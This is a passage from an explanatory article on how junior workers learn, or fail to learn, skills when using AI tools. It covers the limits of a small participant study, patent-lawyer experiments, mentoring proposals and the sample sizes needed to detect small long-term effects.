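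The study is useful for understanding how people make these choices, but not for estimating how common they are. Of the 26 participants, 17 (about 65%) worked under an AI policy or guardrails. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 84%. Nearly two thirds of the participants had a master's degree, so they weren't typical young workers. The study didn't test anyone's skills, so participants who felt that AI had taught them a lot may have been right or may have had the illusion that Autor describes.

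### When AI teaches and when it replaces practice

The experiments suggest that people learn with AI when they still do the part of the task they need to learn. A junior analyst could build a financial model first and then ask AI to find its weaknesses. If AI builds the model, the analyst can still learn by predicting how a change in interest rates will affect the results and then checking. If AI both builds the model and fixes every error, the analyst has little to learn from. Fan cautions that this explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments randomly assigned access to AI or the type of AI tool, not how much thinking people did themselves.

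Beginners also need to know enough to judge the AI's answers, and a senior colleague can help with that. Rousse and Scapini propose an apprenticeship in which novices use AI under human mentors. An employer could add an occasional task done without AI, similar to the patent lawyers' review. Without such a task, a manager who sees only finished work can't tell which juniors are learning.

Hardly anything is known about effects over years. The patent trial lasted three months, whereas lawyers needed seven years' experience to count as senior in it. Fan found no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of whether the learning modes in major AI assistants improve learning. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be easy to miss, because detecting it reliably takes about 1,600 people in each group, and only 91 lawyers in total did the unaided patent task. A loss that small, repeated every few months,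 could add up to a large one by the time a trainee was due for a senior post. To find out, researchers would have to follow new recruits for several years, with AI use that differs between them by chance, and test them regularly without AI.
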